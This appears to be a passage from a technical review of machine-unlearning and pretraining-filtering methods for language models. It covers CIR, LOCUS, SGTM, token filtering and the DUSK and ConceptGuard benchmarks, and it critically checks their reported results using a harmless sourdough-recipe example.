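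$$L = L_{\text{idk}} + \max(0,\, m_f - L_{\text{forget}}) + \max(0,\, L_{\text{retain}} - m_r).$$

Each $L$ on the right is the ordinary prediction loss for one possible continuation. Lowering $L_{\text{idk}}$ makes the model more likely to say that it doesn't know. The second term makes the leaking continuation less likely, but only until its loss reaches the margin $m_f$, a limit that plain gradient ascent lacks. The third term keeps reasoning about other authors plausible and stops acting once the loss is below $m_r$. When $m_r$ was zero, the model started inventing answers from unrelated material, and when it was 3 or more, collapses became more common. Maccoby and Wang settled on 1.

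With this setting, no final answer leaked, and the model coherently declined every question about the forgotten authors. It scored between 0.977 and 1 (perfect) for keeping forgotten material out of the trace. Overall usefulness was at least 0.771, compared with 0.787 for the original model and at most 0.585 for R²MU. Answers to new questions that combined several forgotten facts didn't leak either, although the trace score fell to 0.921 in the smallest test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both labelled the classifier's training sentences and judged most of the results, which is one reason to treat them cautiously.

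Maccoby and Wang describe REDaCT as mitigation during use rather than deletion. Their usefulness score includes questions about other invented authors, real authors and world facts, which makes it a better check on nearby facts than MMLU alone. But the targets were themselves facts, so the experiment did not test whether the facts behind a skill would survive. The classifier may also struggle with procedures. Maccoby and Wang warn that it could miss leaks spread over several sentences, as the steps of a recipe are, and a step such as "Leave the dough for five hours" may look harmless until it appears between the right two steps.

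### Different objectives for different targets

All of these methods assume that one kind of objective can serve many kinds of target. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that dangerous knowledge and toxic language need different objectives. They cite earlier interpretability work suggesting that facts stay in much the same places in a model after it is trained to be helpful and polite. This work also found that toxicity depends largely on later feed-forward layers, and that preference training teaches the model to bypass the toxic directions without erasing them.

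For dangerous knowledge, they use a variant of RMU that changes the direction of activations without also fixing their length, and that learns the balance between forgetting and retention during training. For toxicity, they train simple classifiers to find a direction $w_i$ in each chosen layer $i$ that separates toxic text from other text. The forgetting loss is

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{toxic}}}\left[\sum_i \big(h_i(x)\cdot w_i\big)^2\right],$$

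where $h_i(x)$ is the activation at the last token. The loss reaches zero when the activations have no component along any of the toxic directions.

The objective designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%, while the one designed for knowledge reduced it by only 2–3%. This supports using a separate objective for toxicity, but some of the advantage may come from changing more of the model. The toxicity method changed nine layers, and in a separate test on one model, changing only one or two had little effect. Results for dangerous knowledge were mixed. On a combined score for forgetting and general ability, the new method did better than RMU on three of four models. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0, whereas the model scored 0.29 before any unlearning.

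Atil and colleagues group factual and procedural information together as dangerous knowledge. By their reasoning, the two kinds might need separate objectives if models store them differently, but they did not test this. They measured retained knowledge only with MMLU, so their results don't show whether an objective aimed at procedures would spare the component facts.

### Testing a skill by running it

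In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested existing removal methods on factual recall and on writing code that runs, using public models with up to 8 billion weights. No method did all three of the following: remove an ability selectively, withstand attempts to restore it, and leave neighbouring skills intact.

Editing many layers to remove the ability to program in Perl made the models' success at writing working code drop so suddenly that there was no reliable point at which to stop. Pochinkov and Schoots saw a fairly smooth decline, but they measured next-token prediction. A single wrong line can stop a program from running while barely affecting the average prediction score, which may explain the difference. A recipe that one critical error can ruin is more like a program than like next-token prediction. Gentler edits to one layer caused a gradual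 decline, but training on a handful of examples restored at least half of the lost performance.

Four methods for locating the relevant weights or features either did no better than untargeted changes or gave inconclusive results when compared with changes at random places. Some unlearning that changed the weights only slightly was also undone when Proud and Fram converted them to a less precise number format, because rounding erased the changes. Developers often run models in such formats, so a tester has to examine the version that people will use.

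The facts were hard to remove too. Some models refused direct questions, or no longer ranked the correct completion highest, but still identified the true answer when asked to choose among candidates or reply yes or no. A tester who asked only direct questions would have concluded that those facts were gone, and could make the same mistake when checking whether component facts remain after a skill has been removed. More recent work, such as *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), tries to make removal more selective by first finding the parts of the model that a harmful capability depends on.

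## Removing a harmful use while keeping shared knowledge

An unlearning method is selective if it removes what is specific to the target and keeps what the target shares with harmless work. For sourdough, that means removing the recipe but keeping the facts about yeast. Gradient difference and similar methods damage both kinds of knowledge and rely on the retain set to repair the shared knowledge. The LessWrong post *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* argues that avoiding this damage is better than repairing it. Developers spend millions of dollars getting the weights right, and later repairs are slow and will probably miss some of the damage.

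The difficulty of removing a harmful use should depend on entanglement, which is how much internal structure the unwanted knowledge shares with the knowledge worth keeping. Earlier studies tested this only indirectly, by changing the data or the unlearning method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied entanglement in the model itself. Three recent methods take the model as it is and restrict each weight change to minimize its effect on harmless inputs.

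### Why forgetting one fact weakens others

A model can become less likely to finish "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the fact about Paris, the meaning of "capital" or even the expectation that an answer follows "is". Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight changes that unlearning different facts would produce in a small Llama model. By this measure, unlearning the French capital also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid", a different fact in similar words, 84% as strongly. The effect was about 10% for facts about what salt or diamonds contain, and only 4% for the same fact about the French capital in Portuguese.

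The reason lies in how training changes a layer. Suppose a layer with weight matrix $W$ receives the activation $a$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the forgetting loss with respect to the layer's output. For a single token, one step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^{\top}.$$

For some other input $b$, the layer's output then changes by

$$\Delta W\, b = -\eta\,(a \cdot b)\, g.$$

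The side effect on $b$ grows with the overlap $a \cdot b$. As a toy example, let $a = (10, 1, 0)$ for France and $b = (10, 0, 1)$ for Spain, where the first number represents what sentences about capitals have in common. Then $a \cdot a = 101$ and $a \cdot b = 100$, so the update changes the output for Spain almost as much as the output for France. If the update uses $(0, 1, 0)$ in place of $a$, it still changes the output for France but not the output for Spain.

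The LessWrong post describes a simpler remedy, which is to change a weight only if forgetting and retention would move it in the same direction. Sondej and Yang found that filtering individual weights this way still allows considerable damage, because the side effects extend along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. In the Paris example, removing entire rows and columns from the update cut the ratio of damage to useful forgetting from 33% to 5%.

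### Collapsing common directions

Even rows and columns are too coarse, because each number in an activation contributes to representing many things at once. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes directions instead. It first collects activations from many texts and calculates their mean $m$. It then finds their principal components $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the directions in which the activations vary most around that mean. Before each update, it removes the mean direction and the principal components from the activation:

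$$a' = a - \frac{(a \cdot m)\, m}{\lVert m \rVert^2}, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot p_i)\, p_i.$$

The method processes the gradient $g$ the same way, then changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{pure}}\, a_{\text{pure}}^{\top}$. It assumes that a direction common to many texts is irrelevant to the fact the developer wants to remove. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, but any number between 12 and 48 worked about equally well.

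CIR works with any forgetting loss. When Sondej and Yang lowered the score of the unwanted answer at the model's output, the model stopped stating the answer but could still pick it out of a list. They therefore chose a loss that acts on the feed-forward layers:

$$L_f = \frac{\max(0,\; z \cdot z_0)}{c}.$$

Here $z$ is a layer's current output, $z_0$ is its output in the original model, and $c$ is the average squared length of the original outputs. The loss reaches zero once the current output has no positive component in the direction of the original output.

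Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with facts from WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They stopped unlearning as soon as the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then trained the model on some facts from the same field and tested it on others, to see whether the lost knowledge came back. After this retraining, CIR's reduction in biology accuracy was 80 times that of the better of two competing methods, even though they had allowed the competitors 30 times as much damage. The factor is so large partly because the better competitor had little lasting effect. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so that competitor's reduction was at most about 1.25 points.

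The same experiments suggest that more selective forgetting lasts longer. Forgetting that occurred before damage reached the 0.1% limit mostly lasted, while forgetting that came with more damage usually disappeared with further training. Sondej and Yang think that less selective methods break general representations, which later training on related texts easily repairs.

For a procedure, the link between "common" and "irrelevant" is less reliable. Mixing, waiting and heating occur in many recipes, so CIR would rightly protect them. But if a procedure is just a new combination of common steps, CIR might have little left to target. The choice of texts for calculating the principal components also matters. Sondej and Yang got their best results using the forget set, which covered many unrelated facts. If a forget set contained only sourdough recipes, the texts would have sourdough in common,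 and CIR could protect the knowledge it should remove. A developer could use a broader set of texts, but nobody has shown that this works for procedures. Sondej and Yang expect a similar problem with tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the harmful representations are common in ordinary text.

Their results also cover only short facts. They started from a version of WMDP from which earlier researchers had removed the questions that test skills, then kept only questions with answers under 60 characters.

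### Protecting what harmless queries use

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, starts from the knowledge to keep. The method runs harmless queries on subjects close to the target through the model and records the activations $h$ that enter a chosen layer. Over all $N$ tokens, it calculates

$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h} h\,h^{\top}.$$

The leading eigenvectors of $K$ are the directions that harmless queries use most. The method puts enough of them into a matrix $V$ to account for 95% of the activations' average squared length, and builds the projector

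$$P = I - V V^{\top},$$

which removes the part of an activation that lies along the protected directions. Every weight change $\Delta W$ then becomes $\Delta W P$. If a harmless activation lies entirely within the protected space, $Ph = 0$, so the change has no effect on it.

In two dimensions, suppose that all harmless activations lie along $(1, 0)$. Removing the part of an update that lies along this direction changes the row $(3, 2)$ to $(0, 2)$. The update then has no effect on the output for the harmless input $(1, 0)$, but it changes the output for a harmful input $(1, 1)$ by 2 instead of 5, because that input also lies partly along the harmless direction. In the final quarter of the attention layers, 8% of the dimensions were enough to hold 95% of the harmless activity, which left most dimensions available for unlearning.

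One version of the method trains a small add-on to the weights by gradient ascent on cybersecurity texts, with a limit on how far the loss can rise. Another version, which needs no training, finds the main directions of the harmful texts, forms a projector $P_f$ onto them, and subtracts their contribution outside the protected space: $W' = W - W P_f P$.

Ronchetti used queries from *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026), a benchmark of paired harmful and harmless requests, to choose the protected directions and to test the result. The trained version cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every harmless one. However, its accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusal and leaves the facts in place. Results on SmolLM3-3B fit this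 explanation, since that model almost never refused to begin with and unlearning hardly changed its behaviour. On Granite-4.2-3B, the WMDP score fell more, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but the MMLU score fell further still, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

The choice of texts also suggests that the models are refusing. The method used texts about cybersecurity, but the test requests cover many other subjects, including fraud and disinformation. Losing knowledge of cybersecurity wouldn't explain why a model stopped helping with those.

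The perfect score on harmless requests measures only whether the model answered, so a model that got every fact about yeast wrong could also score 100%. Ronchetti also lists no change on this measure for a version without the projector, so the score can't show that the projector protected anything. MMLU does test correctness, and on Qwen3.5-4B it fell by only about one point, but so did the score for hazardous knowledge. The method also doesn't guarantee that facts outside the protected space are preserved, so to protect what brewers know about yeast, a developer would have to include queries that make the model use that knowledge.

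### Finding what a capability depends on

LOCUS, the method in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, narrows the changes further by locating the target before protecting everything else. It pairs each hazardous question $x_h$ with a harmless question $x_b$ that a language model has rewritten to keep the topic and structure. It then swaps activations between the two. Let $s(x)$ be the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer to the average of the others. The score of a module $l$ (a part of a layer) is

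$$C_l = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x_h) - s(x_h;\, h_l^h \leftarrow h_l^b)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[s(x_b;\, h_l^b \leftarrow h_l^h) - s(x_b)\big].$$

The arrow means the activation on its right replaces the one on its left. The first term is large if the model stops giving the answer when the module receives the harmless activation. The second is large if the hazardous activation alone makes the model more likely to give the answer. LOCUS works down from whole layers to individual modules, keeping the highest-scoring fifth at each level. By default, it then allows changes to only 1% of the weights in the remaining modules.

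Next, LOCUS looks for the directions that separate hazardous questions from their harmless partners. It takes the difference $\delta_i$ between the two activations in each pair and finds the leading eigenvectors of the average of $\delta_i \delta_i^{\top}$. These form a basis $V_h$ for the capability. A second basis, $V_u$, comes from separate harmless texts and represents useful abilities. LOCUS removes the useful part from the capability directions, then removes what is left from the weights:

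$$Q = \operatorname{orth}\big[(I - V_u V_u^{\top})\,V_h\big], \qquad W^{(0)} = W\,(I - \lambda\, Q Q^{\top}).$$

The function "orth" turns the remaining directions into a set at right angles to each other, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. Ronchetti's method can change anything outside the protected space, but LOCUS changes only the directions there that mark the hazardous questions. The capability and useful directions overlapped by 0.19 to 0.32 across the models and subjects tested, where 0 is no overlap and 1 is complete overlap. Some of what the model uses to answer the hazardous questions is therefore also useful elsewhere, and LOCUS deliberately leaves that part unchanged.

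A final round of training catches what the edit missed. With the gradient $g$ of the forgetting loss written as a vector, and a basis $Q_u$ for the weight changes to which useful abilities are most sensitive, the update is

$$g^{\perp} = (I - Q_u Q_u^{\top})\,g, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(M \odot g^{\perp}).$$

The mask $M$ contains a 1 for every weight that may change and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Because the mask is applied after the projection, the update is no longer exactly perpendicular to the useful directions, but their alignment averaged only 0.028 on Qwen3-8B, where 1 is complete alignment.

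On Qwen3-8B, average WMDP accuracy fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its usefulness. The paper defines usefulness as the average share of original performance kept on four multiple-choice benchmarks and a text-prediction test. Its usefulness averages for the competing methods can't be right, because each is higher than all five results it averages. The last column of the table shows the averages recalculated from the individual scores.

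| Method | WMDP accuracy (%) | Usefulness kept, as published (%) | Usefulness kept, recalculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8 | 87.4 | 79.0 |
| Gradient difference | 41.3 | 91.2 | 86.9 |
| Representation-based method | 42.9 | 94.0 | 91.6 |
| LOCUS | 38.9 | 95.8 | 95.8 |

The correction makes LOCUS look better by comparison, but the error is also a reason to be cautious about the other figures. Even so, 38.9% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, and more than a third of the original margin remained.

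LOCUS was selective between hazardous subjects. After it removed biology, accuracy on biology questions fell from 64.8% to 37.8%, while cybersecurity fell only from 61.7% to 61.2% and chemistry from 59.9% to 59.3%. But cybersecurity shares few facts with biology, and the paper gives no separate score for harmless biology, the knowledge most at risk. The average over all MMLU subjects fell by 2.5 points, but a small average drop can hide a large drop in one subject, as RMU's results on virology showed.

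The search for important modules was useful but imperfect. The top 20% of modules accounted for about 58% of the causal effect when the researchers pooled the three subjects, but only 45–49% for each subject separately. Adding or averaging the scores couldn't produce a pooled share above all three, so the researchers must have combined them another way or made a mistake. By either figure, much of the effect lies outside the top modules. Still, editing the modules that LOCUS found lowered WMDP accuracy more than editing the same number of random ones, at least when that number was small. This is more encouraging than Proud and Fram's results with other ways of locating a capability.

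The researchers also tried to bring the knowledge back. Pushing the model's activations towards the hazardous subject restored some accuracy for every method, as did brief training on that subject. Accuracy generally recovered more slowly with LOCUS. In a separate test, they trained the unlearned models on biology questions and measured accuracy on WMDP biology during training. The original Qwen3-8B scored 64.8%.

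| Method | Before further training (%) | A quarter of the way through (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 61.0 | 64.5 |
| Gradient difference | 40.7 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Representation-based method | 42.3 | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| LOCUS | 37.8 | 44.5 | 58.4 |

By the end, the LOCUS model had regained about three-quarters of what it had lost. LOCUS had looked much better on a different check, in which a simple classifier reading the middle layers could identify the right answer only about 31.5% of the time, compared with 67–68% after gradient ascent or the representation-based method. That result alone doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because information the classifier can't detect may still be in the weights or be easy to relearn.

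### Shared facts in DUSK

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested in *DUSK* whether facts survive unlearning when they appear in both the text to forget and the texts to keep. They invented 120 professors, each with 20 facts such as a birth year, a department and a hobby. They then wrote five documents in different styles, including an interview, a career timeline and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 professors who appear in no other. The task is to unlearn one document. A perfect method would remove the 12 professors found only in that document and keep the 60 shared ones, because the other four documents still describe those 60.

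No other text mentions the invented professors, so it is possible to train a proper reference model. Jeung and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on all five documents and a second, the reference, on only the four to keep. They then applied nine unlearning methods to the first copy. The table shows some of the results. The first three columns show how closely the models' answers match the wording of the correct ones, on a scale up to 100, and the last shows the average score on six general benchmarks.

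| Model | Unique facts to forget | Shared facts | Other facts to keep | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Reference model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient difference | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with retention loss | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
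| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

No method came close to the reference model. RMU lowered scores by 28.7 points on the unique facts and 24.6 on the shared ones, so it removed nearly as much shared knowledge as unique knowledge. NPO did best by this comparison, losing about six points of shared knowledge for every ten points of unique knowledge it removed. One of the other methods lost more shared knowledge than unique. General ability stayed within a few points of the reference model's.

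Gradient difference trained the model directly on retain documents that contained every shared fact, yet the shared score still fell by about a third. Including facts in the retain set therefore does not guarantee that the model will keep them.

The stopping rule makes the methods look somewhat worse than they might be. Jeung and colleagues ended each run when the score for the other facts to keep first fell below 70, so every method in the table had already done noticeable damage. But their plots of earlier stages show shared and unique knowledge falling together for almost all methods, so stopping sooner would mainly have meant forgetting less. They did not test CIR, LOCUS or Ronchetti's method, which are meant to avoid this kind of damage.

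### Harmful and harmless uses in ConceptGuard

DUSK contains no harmful content. Kale and Harris built ConceptGuard around subjects that people can use for harmful or harmless purposes, with 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts. The most common are cybersecurity, with 302 pairs, and social engineering, with 219. The harmful text in each pair is an unsafe answer that GPT-3.5 gave to a harmful request. For the other text, GPT-5 rewrote the request as a harmless one about the same concept and answered it at similar length.

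Kale and Harris first trained each model on both halves, then used four methods to unlearn the harmful one. A language model judged the results. It gave each answer to a harmful request a score for harmfulness and each answer to a harmless request a score for helpfulness. For a model $f$ and a concept $c$, the separation is the difference between the average scores:

$$\text{Sep}(f, c) = \text{Help}_c(f) - \text{Harm}_c(f).$$

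The overall score, called contextual separation, is an average of these differences, weighted by the number of requests for each concept:

$$\text{CtxtSep}(f) = \sum_{c} w_c\, \text{Sep}(f, c).$$

Because every harmful request has one harmless partner, this score equals the model's overall helpfulness minus its overall harmfulness. A model that helps with everything and one that produces only gibberish both score around zero. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its earlier version. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of unwanted words. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

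| Model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with retention loss | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Refusal training | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Retain-only reference | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

RMU's separation is 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31, half that of the reference model, which Kale and Harris trained only on the harmless texts. RMU is 0.15 less helpful than the reference and 0.16 more harmful. For refusal training, they started again from the original model and trained it on the harmless texts and short refusals of all the harmful requests. The resulting model is slightly less helpful than RMU but much less harmful, with a separation of 0.48 − 0.05 = 0.43.

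Refusal training's lead doesn't show that it removes knowledge better, because the judge rates only answers, and a model that refuses may still have the ability. Similarly, the original Llama already scored only 0.08 for harmfulness, so the retain-only reference may score low because it kept the original's cautious behavior, not because it lacks the knowledge.

Separation also varied by subject. On Llama, all four unlearning methods did best on encryption, social engineering and telecommunications, and automation was always among the three worst subjects. On a small Qwen model, however, automation was among the three best for three of the methods. A method that is selective for one subject or model may therefore not be selective for another.

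Several limits make the exact scores uncertain. Kale and Harris wrote the test requests from the same texts they used for training, so the scores partly measure memorization and may not carry over to requests phrased differently. They used the same untuned settings for all methods, which could put some at a disadvantage. The harmful texts come from GPT-3.5 and the harmless ones from GPT-5, so a model might tell them apart by style. The judge, GPT-5.4, is from the same family as GPT-5 and may favour GPT-5's harmless answers. The benchmark also leaves out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism.

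### From shared knowledge to component facts

DUSK comes closest to checking that component facts survive unlearning, since it tests the shared facts directly and compares the results with a retrained model's. But it treats each professor as either entirely shared or entirely unique, and nothing in the unique profiles depends on the shared ones. A sourdough recipe depends on facts about yeast, so anything that makes a model worse at using those facts could also damage the recipe, and that damage might look like successful unlearning.

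ConceptGuard is closer in the other respect, because both halves of a pair concern the same concept and only the use differs, but the two halves need not rely on the same facts. The judge scores how harmful or helpful an answer is as a whole, without checking whether the steps in a harmful answer would work or whether the facts in a harmless one are right. A model could therefore score well by refusing to give a recipe it has retained, or by giving fluent but wrong answers about yeast.

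Neither benchmark tests whether a model can rebuild a procedure from the facts it keeps. The experiments with CIR and LOCUS do not test this either. They measured forgetting with WMDP questions, many of which are about component facts.

In DUSK, every method lowered the score on shared facts by about a quarter or more, even though those facts also appeared in four documents outside the forget set. Facts about yeast appear in far more texts, so they may be harder to remove.

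## Keeping know-how out, or apart, during training

Applying unlearning to a finished model tends to damage the facts that the targeted know-how shares with harmless subjects. A developer might avoid some of that damage by acting earlier, during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. The developer can filter hazardous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. Another method, localization, keeps those documents in the training data, but the training algorithm steers what the model learns from them into a marked part of the network, which the developer later deletes.

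### Leaving out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on hazardous biology by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. The filter first searches each document for terms from a list, which a language model drew up from WMDP's biology texts. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and rejects those that look hazardous. It should reject instructions for making a pathogen but keep advice to cover your mouth when you cough. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

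In practice, the models' training data was filtered mostly with the word search. The strong filter dropped every document the search flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The weak filter used the classifier only in a short final stage of training.

The filtered models scored at chance when they had to complete statements about hazardous biology without seeing a list of options, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. The models also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. However, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) made the filtered model's slower recovery disappear, and even reverse, without changing what the filter had removed. Slow recovery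 is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of research papers. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model that had never seen a bread recipe could presumably follow one if the prompt included it.

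A single procedure is also a much narrower target than hazardous biology. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering seems to work well for whole fields of science or engineering but not for niche scientific topics or tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar contrast between broad domains of knowledge and narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. The exact quantities in a recipe fit that description, but the general method may not, since Ruis and colleagues found that many documents each contributed a little to a model's ability to solve one kind of mathematics problem.

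### Leaving out words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of documents. They tried to keep medicine out of their models while preserving biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, and training then ignored the model's predictions of those tokens. If $m_t$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other, the loss becomes

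$$\ell_m(x;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-m_t)\,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The model can still read the marked tokens when it predicts later ones. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did, though it still lowered scores on biology questions slightly. With strict token filtering, a model with 1.8 billion weights was about as weak in medicine as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

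Token filtering could in principle keep a sentence about yeast and drop the recipe that follows it. Rathi and Radford already label phrases such as "insert the catheter" as medical, not just the keyword "catheter". But they label by subject, so a fact about how the heart works counts as medical just as the steps of an operation do, and they wanted to remove both.

### Steering knowledge into a removable part

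*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 44%, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. A more lenient filter would let more hazardous documents through. The paper's alternative to filtering, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), is a form of gradient routing, a family of methods that control which weights each training example can change.

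In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. The reserved weights are denoted $\theta_b$ and all the others $\theta_o$. The training rule depends on the label of the text.

| Label | Weights used to predict the text | Weights that change |
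|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | $\theta_b$ only |
| Not biology | $\theta_o$ only, with $\theta_b$ set to zero | $\theta_o$ only |
| No label | All | All |

Leaving out the details of the optimiser, a step of size $\eta$ on a biology text and a step on a text labelled "not biology" are

$$\theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_b}\,\ell(x;\theta_b,\theta_o), \qquad \theta_o \leftarrow \theta_o - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_o}\,\ell(x;0,\theta_o).$$

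The biology step stores what the model learns in the reserved weights, $\theta_b$. The other step trains the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_b$ to zero. In the Wikipedia experiment, every article classified as biology had a label, while 90% of the remaining text had none.

SGTM tolerates missing labels because of an effect called absorption. If an article about cells is left unlabelled, it can change any weight. But by then the model already relies heavily on the reserved weights to predict biology, so much of the update goes to those weights, which the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues saw signs of this in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Even without masking, Spanish texts changed the reserved weights more than the other weights, relative to their size.

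They also measured how much knowledge leaked into the other weights. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

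The table gives the results on Wikipedia. A figure of 38% means an ordinary model could match the result with 38% less computation, so higher figures mean weaker knowledge. Negative figures mean the model's knowledge is better than the ordinary model's. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | General knowledge (%) |
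|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they used the saved computation to train on other articles. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but did far more damage to neighbouring subjects than the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that SGTM preserved more of those subjects than the strict filter and that, throughout training, the SGTM model had less biology knowledge than either filtered model at any given level of other knowledge. Still, 38% is a substantial loss for someone who wants to keep component facts. The deletion was fairly durable. The SGTM model needed about seven times as much further training to regain its biology knowledge as a model unlearned with RMU, and as much as the strictly filtered model.

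### Larger models and finished models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, GRAM, on models with up to 5 billion weights. GRAM adds a small removable module to every feed-forward layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A provider can switch the modules on or off for different users, so one training run replaces the separate runs needed for several filtered models. With complete labels, GRAM closely matched filtering at every model size.

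GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. Its knowledge of the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computation, compared with 85% for filtering. GRAM therefore still left much of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains GRAM's advantage but have not tested this directly.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied localization to mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. Each layer of such a model contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers added new experts and continued training so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and general text changed only the original ones. They then deleted the new experts and used a light round of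 RMU to remove some of the hazardous knowledge that remained.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. After further training on ordinary instructions, it rose to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model unlearned with RMU alone. On another model, Intern-S2, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, so the removal was less durable.

Qwen3.5's average MMLU score fell by 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions, accounted for 57–75% of the decrease across the three models tested. For Qwen3.5, that implies a drop of roughly 20 to 26 points in those subjects. The models evidently lost many ordinary facts about biology and health along with the hazardous ones.

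### Unlearning less entangled models

Researchers can also use SGTM to test whether entanglement makes unlearning harder. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, researchers trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on Wikipedia. They used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps and ordinary training for the rest. They kept the reserved weights because they wanted only to vary how much structure biology shared with other knowledge. To check this, they compared the models' final-layer activations on biology texts with those on other texts. The two sets moved further apart as the share of SGTM rose, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

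They then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to other knowledge at the same amount of forgetting. Under RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the least entangled models had about a quarter as much damage as the model trained without SGTM. The third method trains on texts to keep while pushing the weights away from their starting values. With that method, the damage was lower by a factor of only 1.3, and the margins of error overlapped.

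The data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so they can't explain the difference. SGTM may have changed something besides entanglement, as the paper acknowledges, but this is still the most direct evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage. The practical benefit with RMU was small because it did very little damage to general knowledge in any model.

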